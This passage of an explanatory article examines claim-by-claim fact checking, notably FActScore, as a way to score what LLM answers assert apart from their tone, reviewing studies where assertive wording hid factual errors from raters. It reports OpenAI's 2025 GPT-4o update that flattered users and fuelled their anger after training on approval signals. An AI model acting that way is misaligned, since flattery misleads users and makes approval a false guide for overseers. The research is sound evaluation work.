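# Claim-by-claim fact checking as a way to judge what an AI answer says apart from how it says it

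## Why what an answer says and how it says it need separate measures

Claim-level fact checking is a method for evaluating the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator splits an answer into short factual statements, looks each one up in a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. Researchers developed the method mainly because long answers tend to mix true and false statements, which a single verdict on the whole answer cannot show. The method can also separate accuracy from tone. A date of death is right or wrong whether the answer gives it coldly or kindly, so checking the date should give the same result either way. But developers rely heavily on ratings of whole answers, which tone can influence.

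### How people and models rate answers

When people rate open-ended text from a language model, they usually give it one overall score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) calls this the de facto standard and distinguishes two forms. In an absolute rating, the rater places a single answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise preference, the rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. Both are holistic ratings, meaning that a person or a model judges each answer as a whole.

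Pairwise preferences pile up in very large numbers at Arena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. As Arena's *How It Works* explains, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena counts more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. To turn the votes into a ranking it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first developed for paired comparisons and which Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each AI model receives a strength, β, and the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

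P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger side about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best match the recorded votes. Each vote enters only as a win or a loss, without the voter's reason, so the basic model counts a vote for accuracy the same as a vote for charm. Arena has since added a statistical correction for some features of style.

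Human raters are slow and expensive, and language models now do much of this work. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe such judges as standard practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints typical instructions for them. One prompt asks the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", to write out its reasoning and then to give one integer. Suppose the judge privately thinks an answer deserves 9 for clarity and 5 for accuracy, and another answer the reverse. If it weighs the two equally, both answers get a 7, and whoever reads only the scores will take them for equals. (For factual questions, where the judge's own knowledge may fail, the same book describes a format in which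 the judge also receives a reference answer.)

A rubric makes a rating less holistic by having the rater judge an answer separately on each of a list of criteria fixed in advance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, say that rubrics are transparent and document the basis for each score, but they also recount two old complaints from educational testing. Raters are prone to halo effects, in which a general impression of the work affects the marks for individual criteria, and a rubric can miss whatever its author did not think of. Rubrics also don't necessarily separate tone from facts. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants that Pombal and colleagues examine, has criteria for both accuracy and tone, and both count towards the final score.

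### Why the ratings matter

Developers use these ratings to train models as well as to rank them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning procedure in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the developers update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. According to Yang and colleagues, pairwise preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of such feedback in fields where no program can check the answer. A model trained this way will do more of whatever raises the rating, including things the raters didn't mean to reward.

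Ratings also influence which models reach the public. Developers collect votes before launch by testing unreleased models on Arena under codenames. LMArena has told its users that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released", though the company has an interest in saying so.

In April 2025, user ratings misled OpenAI both in training an update to GPT-4o and in deciding whether to release it. During training, the company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that this change and others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this tendency. Before the launch, a small number of users had tried the model and liked it, but some expert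 testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

A fact check might not have caught the problem, since a reply can feed someone's anger without containing a factual error. Still, approval had served as a substitute for quality, both as a target for training and as a test for release. People who oversee a model have the same difficulty whenever they cannot check its work themselves and instead judge it by how good it seems.

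### Substance and manner

The substance of an answer is what it asserts about the world and whether that is true, relevant and complete. Its manner is how it expresses those assertions, through tone, confidence, warmth, complexity and layout. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of Chatbot Arena drew much the same distinction in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024). They imagined a model A that gives factual, unbiased answers in a few words, and a model B that is less correct but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. They said the question of which is better has more than one dimension. They measured style by length and by the use of headers, bold type and lists. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emotional tone and emoji.

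One part of an answer's manner is the sincerity cue, which is wording that makes a speaker seem honest or caring, such as "I double-checked this for you". Between people, such a cue can be good evidence, because a friend who says it has often done the checking and would be embarrassed to be caught if they hadn't. A language model can produce the same sentence whether or not any check took place. Hosking and colleagues cite research on speech, known as "language ideology", about how a speaker's style and tone bias listeners' judgements of trustworthiness and intelligence. Experiments with AI answers have also found that an assertive tone makes raters miss factual errors.

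How an answer is written matters. A clear layout helps a reader find the dose on a medicine label, and a kind tone may be right for bad news. But it needs its own measure, because in a single score good writing can make up for bad content without anyone noticing. Raters also have a reason to let this happen, since they can see fluency at a glance but need time to look up a fact, and Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts.

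### Splitting an answer into claims

Claim checking is meant to measure part of an answer's substance by itself. It splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularized this unit for judging AI answers under the name "atomic fact". *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) includes instructions for models that do the splitting. Each fact must make sense without the original question and may not contain "this" or "the above". The model may not add background knowledge or infer anything that the answer does not state.

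Claim extraction first turns the answer into a list of atomic claims, and a verifier, either a person or a model, then decides whether the source supports each one. Factual precision is the fraction of claims that are supported. Separating these steps matters for catching errors as well as for setting tone aside. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that when a checker assesses a response as one block, the correct material around an isolated false statement obscures it. A verifier that receives only the false statement doesn't see that material.

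Researchers who compared automatic summaries of news articles in the early 2000s also struggled with subjective overall judgements, and in 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed a similar remedy, the Pyramid protocol. As *QAPyramid* (2024) describes it, experts first break a human-written reference summary into small "content units", which they need to do only once for each dataset. Annotators then mark each unit as present or absent in a machine's summary. Min and colleagues liken their atomic facts to these units, but the two methods check different things. The Pyramid protocol checks whether the machine's summary contains what a good summary should, so it penalises omissions. Factual precision checks whether a source supports what the machine wrote, so it penalises false statements but not omissions.

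Developers also count claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for GPT-5 and older models, gives the percentage of incorrect claims, the percentage of responses with at least one major incorrect claim, and the number of correct claims per response. The last figure helps in interpreting the other two, since a model could keep its errors down by asserting very little.

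### Two answers about Marie Curie

Suppose that someone asks two chatbots for a few facts about the physicist and chemist Marie Curie. One gives a flat answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in 1936.

The other gives a warm one:

> What a lovely person to ask about! Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and then, amazingly, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in 1936. I promise I double-checked this, because I know how much you want to get it right.

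An extractor that looks for facts about Curie finds the same four claims in each answer. The verifier compares them with a source, here the *Marie Curie* page on the Nobel Prize website.

| Atomic claim | Flat answer | Warm answer | Nobel Prize website | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | yes | yes | Warsaw | supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | yes | yes | physics prize, 1903 | supported |
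| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | yes | yes | chemistry prize, 1911 | supported |
| Marie Curie died in 1936. | yes | yes | 4 July 1934 | not supported |

Both answers score 3/4, but a reader who does not know the date may well trust the warm answer more, and its promise covers the wrong year along with everything else. The promise does not affect the verifier, because the extractor removes it, the compliment and the "amazingly" before the verifier checks "Marie Curie died in 1936".

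That makes the extractor's choices important. "I double-checked this" is literally an assertion too, and no biography of Curie could confirm it. If the extractor kept it as a fifth claim, the warm answer would score 3/5, so the attempt to sound trustworthy would lower its score. The size of the claims also matters. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* instructs the model to keep related information together when the same subject and predicate apply to several objects. Under that rule, the two prizes could become one claim, and both answers would drop to 2/3. *QAPyramid* notes that even a careful definition of the atomic unit remains ambiguous. The two Curie answers score the same under either split, provided the extractor divides both in the same way, but their score of 3/4 depends on how it divides them.

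### What the example leaves open

Checking claims removes the influence of style for the Curie answers, because their warm phrases are separate from the facts and can be removed without changing them. But in "she probably died in 1936", the uncertainty is part of the statement, so an extractor has to either keep or drop the "probably". Verifiers, whether people or models, can also have weaknesses, and some of them see more of the answer than a bare claim.

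Claim checking that measures only precision does not penalize omissions. An answer consisting only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 1/1 and beat both of the answers above, although it leaves out both Nobel Prizes. Precision also doesn't measure how claims fit together. Every claim may still pass when a writer puts true events in a misleading order, draws a bad conclusion from good premises, or selects and words true facts in a way that gives a slanted picture of a person.

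Overall ratings are still useful alongside claim checks. Yang and colleagues point out that comparing whole pieces of work may preserve things that experts recognise but find hard to list in advance, such as nuance and strategic judgement. But averaging the two measures can let tone affect the result again. Suppose a judge gives the flat answer 6 out of 10 and the warm one 8 out of 10, purely for tone. Averaging those ratings with the shared precision of 0.75 gives 0.675 for the flat answer and 0.775 for the warm one, so the warm answer again scores higher despite containing the same wrong date.

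## How an assertive tone hides errors from human raters

Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that raters who were looking for factual errors missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. In their data, a factual error also lowered an answer's overall score only slightly. An evaluator who distrusts overall scores can ask raters for a separate mark on factual accuracy. This takes less work than splitting an answer into claims, but it would work about as well only if raters could ignore tone.

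### What a factual error costs an answer

Hosking and colleagues listed ten errors that would count against almost any answer. An answer could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant, badly formatted or factually wrong. It could contradict itself or misstate what the user had written (which they call inconsistency). The chatbot could also refuse a reasonable request or act as if it were a person. The researchers then collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of the time wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest.

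One group of crowdworkers marked each error on a list as present or absent. Another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Nobody could join both groups, which mattered because seeing the checklist changed what raters rewarded. The error markers also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores followed the listed errors more closely than the independent scores did.

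To estimate the cost of each error, Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀).

Here b is the predicted score of an answer without errors, each e is 1 if raters marked that error and 0 if they did not, and each w is the number of points the error takes off. They used the Lasso, a regression that sets a weight to zero when the error adds little to the prediction. Six errors had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request took the most points off, and factual errors and inconsistency took off much less. The errors with zero weight were also the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of outputs, so the result does not mean that raters tolerate harmful answers.

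Factual errors may have a low weight because raters don't mind them much or because they don't notice them. The regression doesn't show which, since the error marks came from crowdworkers, who agreed with each other less about factual errors than about any other type. Either way, a high score is weak evidence that an answer is true.

### Off-topic answers lose marks for accuracy

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer below the one shown beside it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers. They also correctly marked it as irrelevant.

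Raters also marked answers as less factual when they appeared under an unrelated question, even though the instructions had asked them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A correct recipe for sloe gin is still correct under a question about bicycle tyres. Raters found more self-contradictions in the misplaced answers too, although whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question either. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting stayed about the same.

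Hosking and colleagues attribute this to raters' first impressions, which would make it a case of the halo effect. In this test the bad impression came from irrelevance, which is a fault in an answer's content. Their next experiment varied the tone.

### The same models with different tones

Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer in four different styles: "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", in simple words as if for a child, and in complex and technical language. The models produced 1,500 outputs, including a baseline with no such instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each output was.

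The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the three researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and treated their own marks as expert judgements. They left out refusals because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' rate |
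|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those answers as in the hesitant ones. Someone who relied on the crowdworkers' marks would have concluded that telling a model to sound authoritative makes it more accurate. Marks for inconsistency followed the same pattern. Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to impress raters too, but it had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers' factuality marks.

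These raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for each pair of answers checked, and median earnings were a little over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. A rater with so little time has to choose which statements to look up, and has less reason to check one that sounds confident.

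Rating a whole answer's factuality on its own scale does not separate what the answer says from how it says it, because raters still use the prose to decide what needs checking. Annotators who work claim by claim, as in FActScore, must judge every statement, so they cannot skip the ones that sound sure.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of influence is unclear, since raters may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. The wording of the question probably strengthened the correlation with assertiveness, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a persuasive answer is close to being a good one by definition.

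They also offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences may make a model more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Still, the comparison shows that raters can rate a less assertive answer highly.

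### How far the experiment isolates tone

The hesitant answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. That matters because a single mark covers the whole answer. If an answer makes n claims, and each has an independent chance p of being false, the chance that it contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 7 claims has a 13% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 14 claims has a 25% chance. Those figures are close to the rates the researchers found for hesitant and assertive answers, respectively. The assertive instruction may therefore have led the models to make more claims without making any single claim less reliable.

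Length could also explain some of the missed errors, since longer answers take more work to check, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. If crowdworkers had caught a fixed share of the errors, they would have marked more in the assertive answers, but they marked less than a third as many. In the 900-output study, they marked factual errors more often in both very short and very long answers, so length alone did not make them lenient.

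False alarms are harder to rule out, because the published rates do not show how many of the crowd's marks were correct. Some raters may have marked a hesitant answer as wrong simply because it sounded unsure. Tone would then still distort the factuality mark, but partly by making raters too suspicious of hesitant answers.

The expert judgements also have weaknesses. The researchers had written the hidden instructions, knew what they expected to find, and could probably recognise the tones as they read. They concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The samples were also small, with 300 examples split among five conditions, or about 60 each. The rates of 24.6% and 12.5% therefore correspond to roughly 14 and 6 faulty answers, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The evidence that tone affected the crowd is stronger than the evidence about how many errors the answers in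 each tone contained.

### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers so that they would know what the errors were. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each. Some were correct, some contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and some were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

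Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then made a total of 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the answers. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were skilled readers but not specialists in the topics. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, treating each kind of answer as a player that starts at about 1,000 points. As with Arena's strengths, the gap between two ratings predicts the result, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each comparison, a player's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected score. Because the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation over 10,000 random orders.

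| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 | 1200 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 | 1158 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 | 794 |
| Correct with bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 | 1018 |

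Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than brevity or bad grammar, but this holds fully only for the crowd raters, who put answers with several major errors above correct answers that were short or ungrammatical. GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated answers with major errors below short correct ones but above ungrammatical ones, and both preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one. The experts rated answers with major errors well below both short and ungrammatical ones, so the conclusion does not hold for them.

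The crowd's ratings may owe more to inattention than to style. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day against stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A careful reader would be unlikely to miss these errors, yet the crowd's ratings imply an expected score of only 59% for a correct long answer against one with major errors, compared with 83% for the experts. The crowdworkers had good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, but their agreement with the experts was barely above chance. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check, despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiments were much more attentive but still missed most factual errors.

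As a remedy, Wu and Aji proposed the Multi-Elo Rating System, in which judges compare each pair of answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each criterion gets its own Elo rating. This helped GPT-4 a great deal. When it judged accuracy in a separate query, short correct answers rose above those with several minor errors, and ungrammatical answers rose above those with major errors. The system helped crowdworkers little. Even on accuracy alone, they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955, a gap that implies they would prefer the correct answer only slightly more than half the time.

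Style also affected GPT-4's accuracy ratings. The rating for correct answers dropped from 1200 to 1018 when they had grammatical mistakes, although Wu and Aji had planted no factual errors in them. Later work on LLM judges doesn't suggest that the problem ended with GPT-4. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) found that these judges prioritized style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of a model's knowledge.

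### Whether the bias persists

Nobody appears to have repeated Hosking and colleagues' experiment exactly with current models. The closest later test, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), controlled tone more tightly. The researchers took explanations that GPT-4V had written for moral judgements about images and planted omissions, contradictions or invented details in some. They varied the tone by changing only the words that express certainty, such as "might" or "definitely", and checked that these edits did not change the length. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

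About 50% of readers reported an error when the wording was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. These figures include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Confident wording thus made readers less critical, but it hardly changed their agreement with the model's judgement or their trust in the model. The effect was much smaller than in the 2023 data. One reason may be that Park and colleagues changed a few words, while Hosking and colleagues' instructions changed whole answers.

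Tone can also influence people who see no facts. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. In all five languages tested, they relied on confident openings too often, given how often confident answers are wrong. On a standard knowledge test, about 15% of the answers GPT-4o gave with strong expressions of certainty were incorrect. The study measured reliance, not quality ratings, but its design rules out length and content as explanations.

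Raters also judge accuracy poorly when they score it separately. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, shown with various indicators of confidence. The mean rating was 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Large preference datasets give mixed evidence on whether raters favor an assertive tone. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held equal. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset for training assistants. Answering without qualification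 raised it by 8 points among Reddit users. But asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by 8 points in PRISM, a dataset that includes many conversations about values and controversial topics. Raters apparently like certainty more in practical advice than on topics such as abortion or religion. The study excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so it doesn't show whether an assertive tone makes raters miss errors.

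PRISM also shows how little people's stated values reveal about their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that PRISM participants gave factual and informative answers an average importance of 89 out of 100. Yet the scores they gave to answers were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with the textual features meant to represent the qualities they said they valued. However, the ratings date from 2023, and simple textual features are a poor measure of truth.

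In the most recent experiment, Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. When a simulated user pressed it to accept wrong answers, this persona ended with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the model without a persona. Yet people who discussed policy questions with it trusted it less than the model without a persona (3.73 against 4.26 on a five-point scale) and found it less respectful and less satisfying. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and they say they cannot separate the effect of tone from that of agreement. Their result shows that a more accurate version of a 2026 model can still receive lower approval, but it doesn't show that people simply prefer assertiveness,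 since the persona told to hold its position was the one they liked least.

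## Scoring biographies one claim at a time: FActScore

In 2023, Min and colleagues tried FActScore, which involves judging every claim, on biographies from three commercial systems. Two were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the third was PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

They chose claims because sentences are too large a unit. An average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. An evaluator who gives each sentence one verdict must either count a mixed sentence as wrong, which ignores its true part, or add a label such as "partially supported", on which annotators tend to disagree. The choice of unit changes the score a great deal. When Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded GPT-4o's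 biographies against Wikipedia, 79% of the claims passed but only 53% of the sentences. (Part of that gap arises because they dropped subjective claims but kept all the sentences.)

### From a biography to a score

Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They sampled evenly from 20 groups, one for each combination of five levels of fame and four world regions, so that obscure people counted as much as celebrities. They gave each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name, and set aside replies in which the system declined to answer.

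InstructGPT drafted a list of claims for each biography, one sentence at a time, and human annotators corrected the draft. They split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. A different group of annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, then gave each claim one of three labels:

- **Supported** means that English Wikipedia confirms the claim.
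- **Not-supported** means that Wikipedia contradicts the claim or doesn't contain it.
- **Irrelevant** means that the claim has nothing to do with the request, or that it elaborates on another claim that turned out to be unsupported.

One sentence in the FActScore data lists television shows that the performer Ylona Garcia has appeared in. It yields eight claims, slightly reworded here.

| Claim | Label |
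|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several TV shows. | Supported |
| She was on *ASAP*. | Supported |
| "ASAP" is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party". | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme. | Supported |
| She was on *Annika PINTAsera*. | Not-supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme. | Irrelevant |
| She was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. | Not-supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme. | Irrelevant |

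For an answer y with a list of claims A, and a source C, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A).

If this sentence were the whole biography, it would score 4/8, or 50%. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the questions it answers. If the model scored 90% on a second biography and declined to write a third, its FActScore would be (50% + 90%) / 2 = 70%. The refusal would be left out of the average, and the two biographies would count equally even if one were much longer.

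Irrelevant claims lower the score because they stay in the denominator. PerplexityAI, for example, often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its FActScore was 71.5%, but leaving out the irrelevant claims would have raised it to about 85%.

### Three assumptions

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats them:

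1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The researchers picked biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Two annotators labelled the same claims in a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. About 70% of the disagreements arose because the claim was debatable rather than because of carelessness. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but Wikipedia also says that Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one. Wikipedia also contradicts itself at times, giving both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See.

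Treating every claim as equally important is convenient, but it can produce odd scores depending on how an extractor splits a sentence. The instructions for InstructGPT include a model answer that splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of them overlap: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was this in 1969. A biography with the wrong year for the mission would get one claim wrong and score 7/8, while one that called him the Lunar Module Pilot would get all three wrong and score 5/8. Neither score measures how much the mistake would matter to a reader.

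Also, a "Not-supported" claim can still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 such claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and searched the rest of the web for support. They found it for three, including one about a memoir that Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention.

### Results in 2023 and since

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
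| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

Min and colleagues had expected PerplexityAI to score higher than 71.5%, since it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Claims were also less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning, so a rater who checked only the opening sentences would have overestimated the biography's accuracy.

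These figures describe systems from 2023. Bouchard and colleagues used the same grading procedure on 500 biographies from each of five newer models and found that between 65% (GPT-4o-mini) and 79% (GPT-4o) of claims were correct, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73%. OpenAI reports far fewer errors on a test that reuses FActScore's biography questions, which it describes in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Its chart of the results, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the share of wrong claims as 1.0% for the "thinking" version of GPT-5 and 5.7% for the older model o3.

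The two sets of results are hard to compare. OpenAI's models could search the web while they wrote, and so could the model that checked them. Bouchard and colleagues compared each claim with a single Wikipedia article, so a true claim that the article left out would have failed. FActScore depends by definition on the chosen source, so a published score means little unless the source is reported with it.

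### Replacing human checkers with a model

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator. For each claim, it retrieves five short passages from the person's Wikipedia page, places them before the claim and prompts a language model to judge whether the claim is true or false. They compared several versions of the estimator with the human labels.

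| Verifier | Score for InstructGPT | Score for ChatGPT | Score for PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without a source | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA with passages and a second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Without a source, ChatGPT accepted about nine in ten of the claims in its own biographies, although annotators could confirm fewer than six in ten. The verifier therefore needs a source to check each claim against. Even with the passages, ChatGPT overestimated the scores of InstructGPT and itself by 5 to 7 points, because most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it accepted.

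The version in the last row used a small LLaMA model from Meta. It accepted a claim only if the claim also passed a second test, which estimates how likely each word of the claim is given the text of Wikipedia. Its scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were within 1.4 points of the human ones, but its score for PerplexityAI was 10 points below the human one.

ChatGPT was still better than LLaMA at spotting individual unsupported claims. A verifier can be worse at this and still estimate the average more accurately, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If a verifier's only mistakes are wrongly accepting 10 claims out of 100, the score it gives is 10 points too high. If it also wrongly rejects 10, the score is exactly right, although it has made twice as many mistakes. Such a verifier is good enough for ranking models, but not for telling a user whether a particular date is correct.

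Min and colleagues then ran the estimator on 6,500 biographies written by 12 models and by people. Having humans check them would have cost $26,000. The human-written biographies scored highest. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

### How the design limits the effect of tone

In the automatic version of FActScore, the verifier receives one claim and some Wikipedia passages, but not the biography, so the assurances and compliments that the extractor left out don't reach it. It has to judge every claim, and the final score is a count, so a general impression of the answer can't raise or lower the score.

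A bare claim can still mislead a verifier in other ways. When language models checked the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, they accepted it even though they had been given Wikipedia passages, including one that described him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong association between names and nationalities.

The human annotators were more exposed to tone than the automatic verifier, because their instructions told them to skim the whole text first and to read each claim in the context of its sentence. They needed this context to catch misleading omissions, which a verifier that sees only the claim cannot do. For example, a biography might say that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced, which is true, but leave out that they married again. Annotators had to mark that claim Not-supported unless a later sentence mentioned the second marriage.

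The main protection for the human labels was that annotators had to point to evidence. To mark a claim Supported, an annotator had to click on the Wikipedia sentence that confirmed it, or on a whole section if no single sentence did. The instructions prohibited using prior knowledge or other sources. An assertive tone may persuade an annotator that a claim is probably right, but the annotator still had to find support for it on Wikipedia. The rule was looser for subjective statements, which annotators could accept if they seemed reasonable in context.

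FActScore's annotators took about 25 minutes for a task with three biographies, or roughly 15 seconds per claim. They could save effort only by marking a claim Not-supported, which required no evidence, whereas Hosking and colleagues' raters, who also had little time, could save effort by not looking things up. If haste distorted FActScore's labels, it probably made them too strict.

OpenAI's later procedure isolates claims less than the automatic version does. The model o3 first lists the claims in a response. Another copy of o3 then checks them in batches of ten and receives the original response with each batch. Having the response helps the second copy understand claims that depend on context, but also exposes it to every assurance and compliment in the text.

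Min and colleagues let each system write in its usual style rather than varying the tone, and they did not collect overall ratings of the biographies for comparison. Their study therefore did not test whether FActScore is less sensitive to tone than an overall rating, though its design suggests that it is.

### Overall ratings and content units on the same summaries

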